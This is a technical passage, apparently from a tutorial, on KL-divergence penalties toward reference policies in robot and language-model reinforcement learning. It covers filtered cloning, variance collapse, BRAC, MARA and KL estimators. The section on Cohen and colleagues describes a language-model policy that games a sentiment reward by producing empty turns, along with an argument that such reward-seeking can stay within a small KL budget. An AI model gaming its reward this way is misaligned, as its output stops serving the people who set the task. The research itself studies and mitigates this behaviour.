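In the earlier example, the operator used the top, side and rim grasps with frequencies of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose these grasps always earn 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1. When the policy's value is 0.59, the filter removes the rim grasp, which leaves a reference of (0.78, 0.22, 0). Once the policy's value reaches 0.63, the filter also removes the top grasp, leaving only the side grasp. A policy that always grasps from the side then matches the reference exactly, although it is 1.61 nats from the plain clone.

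The filter has much less effect if each grasp succeeds only some of the time. Suppose 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1 are success rates over 100 recorded attempts, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The filter then keeps 42 top grasps, 16 side grasps and one rim grasp, so the reference becomes (0.71, 0.27, 0.02). Because the filter selects attempts by their outcomes, it also keeps a few that succeeded by luck.

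Siegel and colleagues tested both references using only recorded data. On four simulated robots, the plain clone did at least as well as BCQ and another method, both more complex. The exception was Hopper, where only the filtered reference led to a successful policy. Some of the agents that produced the Hopper data had learned a poor way of jumping, and the plain clone mixed their movements with better ones.

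The filter also helped a simulated arm with seven block-handling tasks, from reaching for a block to stacking it. One dataset held attempts at all seven, and some actions that are right for lifting a block are wrong for stacking it. A policy kept close to the filtered clone did well on every task and outperformed that clone. On a real arm, the same method relearned the seven tasks in under 12 hours from about two weeks of logs, while the original training had taken over 200 hours. The researchers did not test the plain clone on the real arm.

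Siegel and colleagues consider a plain clone acceptable when most of the recorded attempts succeed, or when the failures are random and so form no consistent pattern. A filter is more useful when the data comes from several tasks or from people who work in conflicting ways. The filter requires a reward for every recorded step, but a developer can compute it afterwards. The researchers did this for two new tasks, moving a block to the centre and to a corner, and the arm learned both from the old recordings.

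### A clone that is too certain away from its data

Cloned policies for robots often output a normal distribution over actions. A network computes its mean, μ₀, and its standard deviation, σ₀, from the state. For a policy with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence in one action dimension is

D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = ln(σ₀/σ) + ( σ² + (μ − μ₀)² ) / (2σ₀²) − ½

If the means differ by 0.2, the KL term that contains them is 2 nats at σ₀ = 0.1 and 200 nats at σ₀ = 0.01. Its slope, (μ − μ₀)/σ₀², rises from 20 to 2,000. In the can task no action has a value above 1, so at β = 0.1 the 200-nat term becomes a penalty of 20, which outweighs any possible gain.

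*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) shows that cloning can produce such small values of σ₀ in unfamiliar states. Maximum likelihood favours a small σ₀ wherever the demonstrator's actions are predictable, and unfamiliar states have no recorded actions to correct it. In a simulated door-opening task, the clone's variance, σ₀², was small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero away from them. The penalty therefore becomes strongest where the clone's mean is least reliable, which is the opposite of what a developer would want.

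To isolate the effect of variance, the researchers took a reference policy whose mean action achieved 60% of the best performance and set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 in every state. Smaller variances increased the penalties and gradients and slowed or prevented learning. Below 0.001, the gradients became too large for the computer to represent.

Setting a minimum for σ₀ keeps the penalty finite. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) makes a similar assumption in its analysis of behavioural cloning, where it requires a minimum probability to control the KL divergence. But even with a minimum, the penalty still pulls the policy towards a bad mean in unfamiliar states. In the experiments of Rudner and colleagues, the cloned networks already had a minimum variance of about 0.01, and training still went wrong.

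Other fixes helped only partly. An entropy bonus during cloning, which Wu and colleagues use, raised the variance but left it higher near the data than away from it. Averaging several networks prevented the collapse only in some regions. A Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal one, made the gradients grow more slowly as σ₀ shrank, but the policy learned nothing useful on the door task or a second hand-manipulation task.

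Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a model that predicts an action from the recorded actions in similar states. Its predictions become less certain as similarity falls. With a single recorded state and a starting variance of 1, the variance at a distance d from that state is 1 − k², where k = exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)) is the similarity and ℓ is a chosen length scale.

| Distance from the recorded state | Standard deviation | Mean term for a difference of 0.2 |
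|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ℓ | 0.10 | 2.0 nats |
| 0.5 ℓ | 0.47 | 0.09 nats |
| 1 ℓ | 0.80 | 0.03 nats |
| 3 ℓ | 1.00 | 0.02 nats |

The policy therefore stays close to the demonstrator near the data and can explore elsewhere. On the door task, it reached a stable success rate of 90% within 100,000 steps. AWAC, a method that keeps the policy near its data without modelling the recorded behaviour, needed four times as many steps.

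A further test on the door task showed that the variance was responsible. All the reference policies had the same mean, which alone succeeded about 80% of the time. The trained policy succeeded almost every time with the Gaussian process's variance, but with variances from neural networks its success rate never exceeded 20% and eventually fell.

On HalfCheetah, one demonstration of 1,000 steps worked as well as 15. With all 15, ensembles of networks were also competitive, so the Gaussian process matters most when data is scarce. It is slower because the computation needed to evaluate it grows with the square of the number of recorded steps. With 15,000 steps, each round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12. The experiments used joint positions and similar measurements as input, and Rudner and colleagues leave camera images to future work.

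A broad reference policy also gives little protection against a fixed critic's errors. Far from the data, the penalty in the table is almost zero, so the policy favors whatever actions have high critic estimates. The critic in these experiments kept learning, but a fixed critic is least accurate in the states where this penalty is weakest.

### An imitator that is too broad

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that an imitator's breadth becomes dangerous when the policy is good at finding reward. Part of the problem is the direction of the KL divergence. Cloning reduces the divergence from the demonstrator to the imitator, while the penalty limits the divergence from the policy to the imitator. Suppose the demonstrator never throws the can, but the imitator throws it 1% of the time. The divergence from the demonstrator to the imitator is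 only 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has no penalty, even though the divergence from that policy to the demonstrator is infinite.

More demonstrations may not remove the unwanted 1%. Suppose every demonstration of the can task was recorded with the lights on. One hypothesis is that the operator always moves the can to the bin. Another is that the operator does this when the lights are on but holds the arm still when they are off. Both fit the recordings equally well, so if the second hypothesis starts out a thousandth as probable as the first, it is still a thousandth as probable after a million such demonstrations.

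A Bayesian imitator weights each hypothesis by its probability, so when the lights go out it holds the arm still in about 0.1% of attempts. Suppose a flawed reward favours a motionless arm. A policy that always holds still has a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, from the imitator. Once the arm has been still for a while, the imitator predicts that it will stay still, so nearly all of the divergence comes at the start and the total is the same for 10 steps or 400.

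The example requires an imitator that conditions on earlier steps. A clone that receives only the current state might give stillness a probability of 0.001 at every step, and 400 steps would add up to about 2,760 nats. The argument therefore applies more directly to language models, which condition on all the text so far, than to memoryless robot policies.

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for Solomonoff induction, an idealised imitator. Its hypotheses are all those that a computer program can express, and each starts with a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in bits. For every hypothesis about the demonstrator, they construct a second one that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and then predicts actions that earn a high reward.

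The second program is longer by Δ bits, roughly the length needed to describe the event, the reward and the target level of reward, plus a small constant. These added hypotheses hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total probability, so a policy that starts seeking reward after the event is at most Δ · ln 2 nats from the imitator. At Δ = 100, this bound is about 69 nats, however long the policy continues.

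Additional demonstrations rule out only events that have already happened. The simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complicated as the data grows, but more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A KL limit tight enough to prevent near-maximal reward can therefore be relaxed only very slightly as demonstrations are added.

The theorem matters only if near-maximal reward is harmful, which Cohen and colleagues consider likely when a reward differs from what its designers want. It also proves only that a suitable policy exists, and a weak learner may never find it. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and a neural network trained on demonstrations may assign quite different probabilities from Solomonoff induction in unfamiliar states. For example, the variance of robot policies cloned from demonstrations collapses in such states.

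To look for the effect in practice, the researchers trained a language-model policy to play a teacher in a conversation. The open model Mixtral-8x7B played the student and also served as the reference. A separate classifier scored the sentiment of each student reply, and the policy earned a reward for positive sentiment. Conversations lasted 256 tokens, and the policy's design limited its total divergence from the reference to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

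With a KL budget of 20 nats, the policy learned to produce empty turns. The student then gave empty replies too, and the classifier gave each one a neutral score of 0.5. Empty turns are short, so the policy could collect many of these scores in one conversation. It used most of its budget to establish this pattern in the first few turns, and continuing it added little KL. With 10 nats, the policy did the same less consistently.

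A KL limit of 10 nats lets a policy always produce a pattern that the reference model produces once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. If they are right, the policy is further from the people who wrote the training text than from the reference model trained on it.

Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat policy in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat policy in 89%. When conversations were longer but the total limit stayed the same, so that the divergence per token was smaller, empty turns were about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20.

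The experiment supports only part of the argument. It shows that training can amplify a simple, unlikely behaviour with little KL divergence, but not that behaviour tends to be simple because it earns a high reward, as the theorem requires. The evidence comes from one model and one reward, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the policy had not learned to earn much reward.

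The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps the hypotheses about the demonstrator that remain reasonably probable and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true demonstrator is among these hypotheses, no action is more probable under the imitator than under the demonstrator. The policy's divergence from the demonstrator then can't exceed its divergence from the imitator, so limiting divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the demonstrator.

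The lowest probabilities usually sum to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. In the dark, with both hypotheses about the operator still plausible, it would assign zero probability to moving the can and to holding still, so it would call the operator. Requests for help become rarer over time. But nobody has a practical version of this imitator, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend an ensemble of networks as a substitute where mistakes could be catastrophic.

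### Refitting the reference during practice

Online practice supplies data from the unfamiliar states, so a developer might keep fitting the behaviour model to it. Islam and colleagues found that this usually destroys the model when the offline dataset is no longer available. They tested 35 tasks in seven domains of the benchmark OGBench. In three domains a simulated arm handled cubes, a button puzzle and household objects, and in the other four, four-legged and humanoid robots walked through mazes or dribbled a ball. Each agent trained for a million updates on the offline dataset, then practised for a million steps without it.

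All three algorithms use a flow, a generative model that turns random noise into an action and can represent several ways of acting in the same state. IFQL draws 32 or 64 actions from the flow and takes the one with the highest critic estimate. QC does the same with sequences of five actions. FQL trains a second policy to raise the critic's estimate while keeping its actions close to the flow's in squared distance.

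None of these has an explicit KL penalty, but choosing the best of N samples implicitly limits the KL divergence from the policy that generated them. If u is the fraction of samples that score lower than a given action, the choice multiplies that action's probability by N · uᴺ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the chosen actions gives a divergence of ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 2.5 nats for 32 samples and 3.2 for 64.

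On average, all three algorithms did better when the flow stayed fixed than when it kept imitating the agent's recent actions. The difference was largest for IFQL. Stopping the imitation partway through practice recovered part of the benefit:

| Steps of practice before refitting stopped | Final success, two cubes | Final success, ball dribbling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 200,000 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
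| 500,000 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 800,000 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 1,000,000 (never stopped) | 0.40 | 0.19 |

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. In another comparison, FQL's final success rate was zero on both tasks with continued refitting, but 0.98 and 0.30 with a fixed flow. Each setting had only three training runs.

The failure starts when early practice produces a narrow set of attempts. A flow that imitates them soon loses the other behaviours in the offline data. Its error on held-out offline actions rose sharply within the first 100,000 steps. The flow then proposed less varied actions, so the critic received less varied data and became worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones. Making the imitation ten times weaker or stronger did not prevent the collapse.

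Collecting 25,000 steps with the pretrained policy before any updates prevented a complete collapse, but keeping the flow fixed still gave better results. The same pattern appeared with human demonstrations, including the 300 from six operators for the can task. With the flow fixed, online training on these tasks matched a method that kept the offline data.

A fixed reference must be able to represent the variety in the recorded data, and IFQL failed when a fixed normal distribution replaced its flow. Islam and colleagues also removed the imitation term from ReBRAC, whose policy is a single normal distribution, and it failed too. This is weaker evidence, because without that term ReBRAC had no separate reference.

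The Gaussian process corrects the variance but has the same limit, because it too predicts a single normal distribution in each state.

A fixed flow still supported improvement when it was pretrained on noisy, low-quality recordings, presumably because some of the actions it proposed were good and the critic learned to pick them out. All the tests kept the same physical dynamics during practice. Islam and colleagues expect that the reference would eventually have to adapt if the environment changed substantially.

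### Pretrained policy or recorded data

When the dataset is still available, the developer has to decide whether to rely mainly on it or on the pretrained policy. In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) propose relying on whichever has the higher average return. They tested this rule in 63 settings (21 task-dataset pairs, each with three pretraining methods) and ran each setting ten times.

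| Pretrained policy compared with the recordings | Prediction | Settings | As predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Methods that preserve the policy win | 32 | 24 |
| About the same | No clear winner | 8 | 2 |
| Worse | Methods that reuse the dataset win | 23 | 19 |

The rule was right in 45 of 63 settings, and the opposite side won in only three. In the other 15, the rule either predicted a winner when there was none or failed to predict one when there was. Always relying on the pretrained policy would have been right in 27 settings. When the two returns were about the same, the rule failed in six of the eight settings, but the differences were usually small.

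The critic's error on the offline data helps explain the results. In a representative setting where the pretrained policy was worse than the offline data, training without that data made the error rise above 1,000, and the critic's values diverged. Where the pretrained policy was better, the error peaked near 100 and the values did not diverge.

When Li and colleagues classified the settings by the critic's estimates instead of the measured return, the rule was right in only 51% of them, and the opposite side did better in 30%. A developer should therefore run the pretrained policy a few dozen times to measure its return before deciding.

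In the can task, for example, all 300 demonstrations from the six operators succeeded, while a clone that received only the current state succeeded 86% of the time, so the rule favours the recordings. The clone that remembered earlier steps succeeded every time, so it ties with the recordings under the rule.

The study did not test a KL penalty towards a stored policy, so it gives only indirect evidence about which policy to use as the reference. To preserve the pretrained policy, it either ran a warm-up of 5,000 steps before any updates or kept the offline algorithm's restrictions. The warm-up beat the restrictions in 27 of the 32 settings where the pretrained policy was better than the data. The restrictions did better only when the policy was already close to optimal, which suggests that a strong penalty towards a mediocre policy would hold back learning.

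Average return also doesn't measure how many different states and actions a dataset covers. A dataset of only mediocre attempts can have the same average as one that mixes excellent attempts with failures. An advantage-filtered clone could learn from the excellent attempts in the mixed dataset, but the mediocre dataset would offer little worth selecting.

Even when the recordings are better than the pretrained policy, a plain clone of them may not be a good reference. In the can example, the policy that performed worse than the recordings was a clone of them. The methods that performed best in such settings used offline replay, which avoids the clone's errors by training on the recordings directly.

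## Writing the penalty into the training algorithm

An actor-critic method trains a policy (the actor) and a critic together. The outline below adds a KL penalty to an online actor-critic method. Q̄ is a slowly changing copy of the critic, which keeps the critic's training targets steady.

```
start with a policy π, a fixed reference π_ref, a critic Q and its slow copy Q̄
repeat:
    act with π and store each step (s, a, r, s') in the buffer
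    draw a batch of steps (s, a, r, s') from the buffer

    # critic update (leave out if the critic is fixed)
    draw a' from π(·|s')
    target = r + γ · ( Q̄(s',a') − β_critic · KL(s') )
    adjust Q to reduce ( Q(s,a) − target )²
    move Q̄ a little towards Q

    # policy update
    draw a_new from π(·|s)
    adjust π to increase Q(s,a_new) − β_policy · KL(s)
```

The outline leaves three decisions to the developer: which direction KL(s) measures, whether β_critic is zero, and how the program computes KL(s) from samples.

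### The direction of the divergence

The usual penalty is D_KL(π ‖ π_ref), the KL divergence of the policy from the reference. To estimate it, the program samples actions from the policy and compares their log-probabilities under the policy and the reference. It can sample as many actions as it needs, but the reference must assign sensible probabilities to actions the demonstrator may never have taken.

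The opposite penalty, D_KL(π_ref ‖ π), is an average over the reference's actions. Since ln π_ref does not depend on the policy, reducing this penalty means raising the average of ln π(a|s) over those actions, which is behavioural cloning. If the reference is the behaviour policy, the recorded actions can serve as samples, so the developer needs no clone. But states reached only during online training have no recorded actions, so there the program must either sample from a clone or omit the penalty.

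Papers use "forward" and "reverse" inconsistently for the two directions of the KL divergence, so it is safer to check the formula. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses "reverse" for the divergence from policy to reference, while *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) uses it for the divergence from reference to policy. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) applies both words to the divergence between the learned policy and the best penalised policy, rather than the reference.

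*Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) gives the usual account of how the two directions of the KL divergence differ when a distribution with one peak is fitted to a target with several. Minimising the divergence from the fit to the target is "mode-seeking" because the fit settles on one peak. Minimising the divergence from the target to the fit is "mass-covering" because the fit spreads over all the peaks, even if that puts high probability on the gaps between them.

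The two recorded routes around an obstacle are centered at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A normal distribution can either follow one route or cover both with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.01.

| Policy | Divergence from policy to recordings | Divergence from recordings to policy |
|---|---|---|
| Follows one route | 0.69 nats | 99 nats |
| Spreads over both | 18 nats | 1.6 nats |

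GX-Chen and colleagues show that this account is a poor guide to KL penalties in general. It assumes a policy too simple to match its target. In their simulations, a normal distribution behaved as described, but a policy with a separate probability for each option came close to a target with several peaks whichever direction of KL was used. A penalised policy's target also differs from the reference, because it balances reward against closeness to the reference, and the direction of the penalty changes where that balance lies.

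For the penalty from reference to policy, the best policy in a single state is

π*(a) = β · π_ref(a) / ( Λ − Q(a) )

where Λ is larger than every Q(a) and makes the probabilities sum to 1. The usual direction gives the exponential formula derived earlier. The earlier three-action example shows how much this matters. The reference takes A, B and C with probabilities 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001, the critic values them at 1, 2 and 10, and C is really worth 0.

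| β | Probability of C, policy to reference | True value | Probability of C, reference to policy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002 | 1.11 | 0.008 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 1.11 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 1.06 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.12 |

At β = 5, the usual penalty, from policy to reference, contains the critic's error, but the opposite penalty does not. The opposite penalty depends on how much probability the policy takes away from the reference's actions and almost not at all on where that probability goes. It is about 0.69 nats when half of the probability moves to C, and would be nearly the same if the reference never took C. The usual penalty for the same move is 2.76 nats, and would be infinite if the reference never took C. The usual penalty therefore protects better against a fixed component that overrates rare actions, provided that the reference's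 probabilities for those actions are trustworthy.

The direction of the KL penalty matters less while the policy stays close to the reference, because the two divergences are then almost equal. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that the penalty from policy to reference worked better, but this result comes from training only one small language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on mathematics. The paper suggests that the penalty in the opposite direction kept the policy's answers more varied than was useful.

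### In the critic's target or only in the policy update

Wu and colleagues call the penalty policy regularisation if it enters only the policy update, and a value penalty if it also enters the critic's target. In the outline, policy regularisation sets β_critic to zero, and a value penalty sets β_critic equal to β_policy.

Unlike policy regularisation, a value penalty takes future departures from the reference into account. Suppose two grasps are equally common under the reference and lead to equal rewards, but after the side grasp the policy will be 0.5 nats from the reference in each of the next 10 steps. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, a value penalty lowers the critic's estimate for the side grasp by about 0.47. Training then steers the policy away from situations in which it will depart from the reference. Policy regularisation penalises each departure only when the policy reaches the state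 where it occurs, so the critic's estimates for the two grasps stay equal.

Looking ahead to future penalties can harm the critic's training if the reference is faulty. A clone whose variance collapses in unfamiliar states produces enormous penalties there, and a value penalty includes them in the critic's targets. Rudner and colleagues report that the gradients of the critic's loss can grow without limit, much like those of the policy's loss.

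The value penalty cannot be used with a completely fixed critic, because it works by changing the critic's training target. If the fixed part is a reward model or a dynamics model, the critic still learns, so the penalty can be placed in the critic's target or in the policy update. Developers of language models often subtract the penalty from the reward at each token. This also accounts for penalties at future steps, but the return then already includes the current step's penalty, so the policy update should not subtract it again.

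### What BRAC compared

Wu and colleagues built BRAC (behaviour-regularised actor-critic) in 2019 to test such choices one at a time. They used four robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. For each robot, they trained a policy with soft actor-critic until it reached a moderate score, then recorded five datasets of a million steps each. One dataset contained the policy's own actions. Two included random actions at a rate of 10% or 30%, and two included actions with added Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.3. A fifth of each of these four datasets was entirely random movement.

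They tried six learning rates and five penalty strengths for every method on every robot and kept the combination with the best average over the five datasets. Each result is the average of five training runs.

| Choice | Finding |
|---|---|
| Fixed or adaptive penalty weight | Fixed was modestly but consistently better |
| One, two or four critics | One sometimes failed, and four were only slightly better than two |
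| Minimum of two critics, or a mixture of minimum and maximum | The minimum was slightly better, except on Hopper |
| Value penalty or policy regularisation | The value penalty was slightly better in most cases |
| Four ways of measuring divergence | None was consistently better or worse |

The comparison of fixed and adaptive weights used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of distance between samples, instead of KL. The adaptive version raised the weight whenever the distance exceeded a limit. With the limit that earlier work recommended, the distance was almost always too large, so the weight kept rising and the method behaved like one with a large fixed weight. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about adaptive KL coefficients.

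The four divergence measures were MMD, two estimates of KL and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. One KL estimate used a cloned policy. The other KL estimate and the Wasserstein distance used a discriminator trained on actions from the policy and the recordings. Using a discriminator instead of a clone made results more sensitive to settings. The value penalty was also slightly more sensitive than policy regularisation, so its small advantage may disappear if a developer can't do much tuning.

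The KL value penalty with a cloned reference clearly outperformed BCQ, the method of Fujimoto and colleagues. Soft actor-critic without a penalty worked only on HalfCheetah, and cloning never beat the partly trained policy that produced the data. But Wu and colleagues chose the settings by running policies in the simulator, which a developer with only offline data could not do. KL looked worse than MMD when it used the settings that suited MMD, but tuning each separately removed the difference. The critic's average estimate was a poor indicator of performance, so it could not replace the simulator runs.

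At test time, BRAC drew 10 actions from the learned policy and took the one with the highest critic estimate. By the earlier formula for the best of N samples, this can move the behaviour 1.4 nats from the policy that the penalty controlled, and no term in training penalises this shift.

ReBRAC, from *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), also penalises both the policy and the critic, but uses the squared distance between actions. For normal distributions with the same fixed width, this is proportional to the KL divergence. Removing only the policy's penalty lowered average scores on five groups of tasks by 99.9% or more. Removing only the critic's penalty changed the averages by between −4.2% and +2.8%, although some individual tasks changed much more.

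The BRAC and ReBRAC results agree. BRAC's value penalty also included a penalty on the policy, so its small advantage came from adding the critic's term. ReBRAC's tests show that the policy's term provides most of the benefit. A developer with a fixed critic can still use the policy's term and therefore, at least on tasks like these, loses only the smaller benefit of the critic's term.

### Rare actions and the support of the data

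From the exponential formula, GX-Chen and colleagues derive how a penalty in the usual direction ranks any two actions:

ln( π*(a) / π*(b) ) = ln( π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ) + ( Q(a) − Q(b) ) / β

If two actions have equal value, the second term is zero and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference for any β. Suppose the operator grasped the can by the rim a thousandth as often as from above. For the policy to use the two grasps equally, the rim grasp must be worth more by β · ln 1,000. At β = 0.1 this is 0.69, a large difference in a task whose values lie between 0 and 1. The penalty is the same whether the operator avoided the rim grasp because it fails or never thought of it.

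A very small β has the opposite effect. At β = 0.001, a difference of 0.1 in value makes the better of two equally common actions about 10⁴³ times more likely, so the policy almost never takes the slightly worse action.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B to answer with either 1 or 2 and rewarded both answers equally. Across several values of β, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty produced a model that gave only one answer, usually the 1 it had preferred before this training. The formula explains why the penalty did not balance the two answers, but not why some runs settled on 2, so chance during training probably contributed.

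Their remedy, MARA, changes the reward of every answer y that scores above a threshold. From these answers it picks the one that is most probable under the reference, z, and gives y the reward

R(z) + β · ( ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y) )

The added term cancels the reference policy's bias among the good answers, so the best policy makes them all equally likely. In many runs with MARA, the policy gave 1 and 2 almost equally often.

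MARA can reduce exploitation, even though it gives the largest bonus to the rarest answers, because it discards the original scores above the threshold. In the three-action example with β = 1 and a threshold of 2, B and C each get a probability of 0.19, and the policy earns 1.00 instead of 0.16. If the threshold is above 2, only C passes and MARA changes nothing.

Another approach, a support constraint, limits the policy to actions that appear in the recordings, regardless of how often they appear. The support of a distribution is the set of actions with nonzero probability. A policy that always grasps from the side stays within the support of the operator's distribution (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), so the constraint would not penalize it.

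BEAR, the method of Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, aims at such a constraint through MMD:

MMD² = E[ K(x,x′) ] − 2 · E[ K(x,y) ] + E[ K(y,y′) ]

Here x and x′ come from the policy, y and y′ come from the recorded behaviour, and K measures how similar two actions are. The formula needs samples from both distributions but no probabilities. If K is 1 for identical grasps and 0 otherwise, the comparison with KL is simple:

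| Policy | KL divergence to the reference | MMD² |
|---|---|---|
| Always from the side | 1.61 nats | 1.14 |
| Always by the rim | 2.30 nats | 1.34 |
| Always a grasp that the recordings lack | infinite | 1.54 |

Exact MMD still depends on how often actions occur in the data, so it only approximates a support constraint. It penalizes rare actions little more than common ones, and unlike KL, it gives a finite penalty to actions that never occur. Even an exact support constraint would let the policy use the rim grasp every time, so it depends on a critic that rates recorded actions correctly, which a fixed critic may not do for the rarest ones.

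Wu and colleagues found no benefit from matching support. KL did about as well as MMD, and two measures designed for support matching showed no clear advantage in brief tests. They suspect that noise in their data varied the states the robots reached more than the actions recorded in any one state, which would make distribution and support hard to tell apart. They expect the distinction to matter more in problems with few states or a single decision.

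### Penalties inside weighted imitation

Some methods approach the best penalised policy without ever computing a KL penalty. They treat that policy as a target and minimise the divergence from the target to the learned policy. The target is the behaviour policy reweighted by exp(A/β), so an average over the target is a weighted average over recorded steps. The method therefore maximises

E[ exp( A(s,a)/β ) · ln π(a|s) ]

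where the average runs over the offline dataset. A(s,a) is the advantage, the difference between the action's estimated value and the average for the state. This is cloning in which better actions count for more. AWR (advantage-weighted regression) estimates the advantage from recorded returns, and AWAC (advantage-weighted actor-critic) estimates it with a learned critic. Siegel and colleagues' filter is a cruder relative, with weights of only 0 and 1.

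The operator's three grasps have estimated values of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1. With β = 0.1, their weights are 1.1, 8.2 and 0.007, and the resulting policy chooses them with probabilities 0.32, 0.68 and 0.0003.

The method updates the policy using value estimates only for recorded actions, and it needs no model of the behaviour policy. Errors in those estimates can still distort the update. If the critic overestimates the value of a recorded action by 0.5, that action's weight rises by a factor of 148 at β = 0.1.

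The usual account of mass-covering does apply here, because the target stays the same while the policy fits it. A policy with a single normal distribution may end up between the two routes around the obstacle and hit it. *Revisiting Generative Policies* notes that more expressive policies, such as diffusion models, may reduce this tendency.

Online training also changes the behaviour that the method keeps the policy close to. Once the buffer contains new steps, the weighted average covers both old and new actions, so the implied reference becomes a mixture of the recorded behaviour and the agent's own. This reference moves further from the recorded behaviour as training continues, unless the developer uses offline replay.

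### Policies that build an action in steps

A diffusion policy turns random noise into an action through N small denoising steps. It can represent several ways of acting in the same state, but an ordinary KL penalty needs the probability of the final action, which is hard to compute.

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, penalise the whole denoising path instead. Their method, BDPO, first trains a reference diffusion model on the offline dataset. Both models start from the same noise distribution, and each denoising step is a normal distribution with a known width σₙ. The divergence between the paths is therefore a sum of simple terms:

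D_KL(path) = E[ Σₙ ‖ μₙ − μₙ,ref ‖² / (2σₙ²) ]

where μₙ and μₙ,ref are the average results of step n under the two models. If σₙ is 0.2 and the averages differ by 0.1 in each of five steps, the total is 0.625 nats.

The path divergence is never smaller than the divergence between finished actions, because two models can reach the same action through different denoising steps. Gao and colleagues prove that the best policy is still the same under either penalty. The two divergences are equal if the policy, given the action it ends with, denoises exactly as the reference would. A real policy with a limited number of normally distributed steps may only approximate this.

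Like a BRAC value penalty, the path penalty enters both the critic's target and the policy update. BDPO also learns a value for each partly denoised action, so it can improve the policy one denoising step at a time without storing and differentiating the whole path. The paper reports better results on D4RL than earlier offline methods. Its tests use only offline data, so they don't show how the penalty behaves when online training reaches new states.

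### Estimating the divergence from samples

With three grasps, a program can compute the KL divergence exactly. A language model has far too many possible answers for that, so the program estimates the divergence from the answers it samples. Developers commonly use three estimators, all computed for an action drawn from the policy:

k1 = ln( π(a) / π_ref(a) )

k2 = ½ · ( ln( π(a) / π_ref(a) ) )²

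k3 = π_ref(a)/π(a) − 1 − ln( π_ref(a)/π(a) )

For a sampled action with a probability of 0.5 under the policy and 0.25 under the reference, k1 is 0.693, k2 is 0.240 and k3 is 0.193. A single sample is little evidence of which is best, because the estimates are meant to be right on average. The true divergence between the earlier policy (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and reference (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) is 0.109 nats.

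| Estimator | Top grasp | Side grasp | Rim grasp | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.336 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.109 | 0.49 |
| k2 | 0.057 | 0.240 | 0 | 0.124 | 0.10 |
| k3 | 0.064 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.109 | 0.07 |

k1 and k3 are both correct on average, but k3 varies much less, and it is never negative. k2 is slightly wrong on average. To report the divergence during training, k3 looks like the obvious choice.

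### Why a good estimate can give the wrong gradient

Training needs the gradient of the penalty, which tells the program how to change the policy. The penalty is an average over the policy's own actions, so a change in the policy has two effects. It changes the estimate k for each action, and it changes how often the policy takes that action:

∇E[k] = E[ ∇k ] + E[ k · ∇ln π(a) ]

A program that adds k to the loss and differentiates it at sampled tokens computes only the first term, while one that subtracts k from the reward computes only the second. Tang and Munos work out what the first term does for each estimator when there is a single decision.

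For k1, the first term is E[∇ln π(a)], which is zero because the probabilities must sum to 1. The program reports a good estimate of the divergence but applies no penalty and only adds noise to the updates. For k3, the first term is the gradient of the divergence from reference to policy, but the intended penalty is the divergence from policy to reference. For k2, the first term is the correct gradient, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence.

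The second term is correct for k1. For k3, the same algebra gives the gradient of the intended KL divergence minus the gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite direction. The two gradients nearly cancel when the policy is near the reference. Further away, if the policy has started to give one of the reference's actions too little probability, the subtracted gradient pushes that probability even lower.

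In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested the four combinations of k1 and k3 on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using mathematics problems whose answers a program could check.

| Estimator and place | What the penalty reduces, for a single decision | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | D_KL(π ‖ π_ref), as intended | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Nothing | Unstable at some values of β |
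| k3 in the reward | D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) − D_KL(π_ref ‖ π) | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | D_KL(π_ref ‖ π) | Stable |

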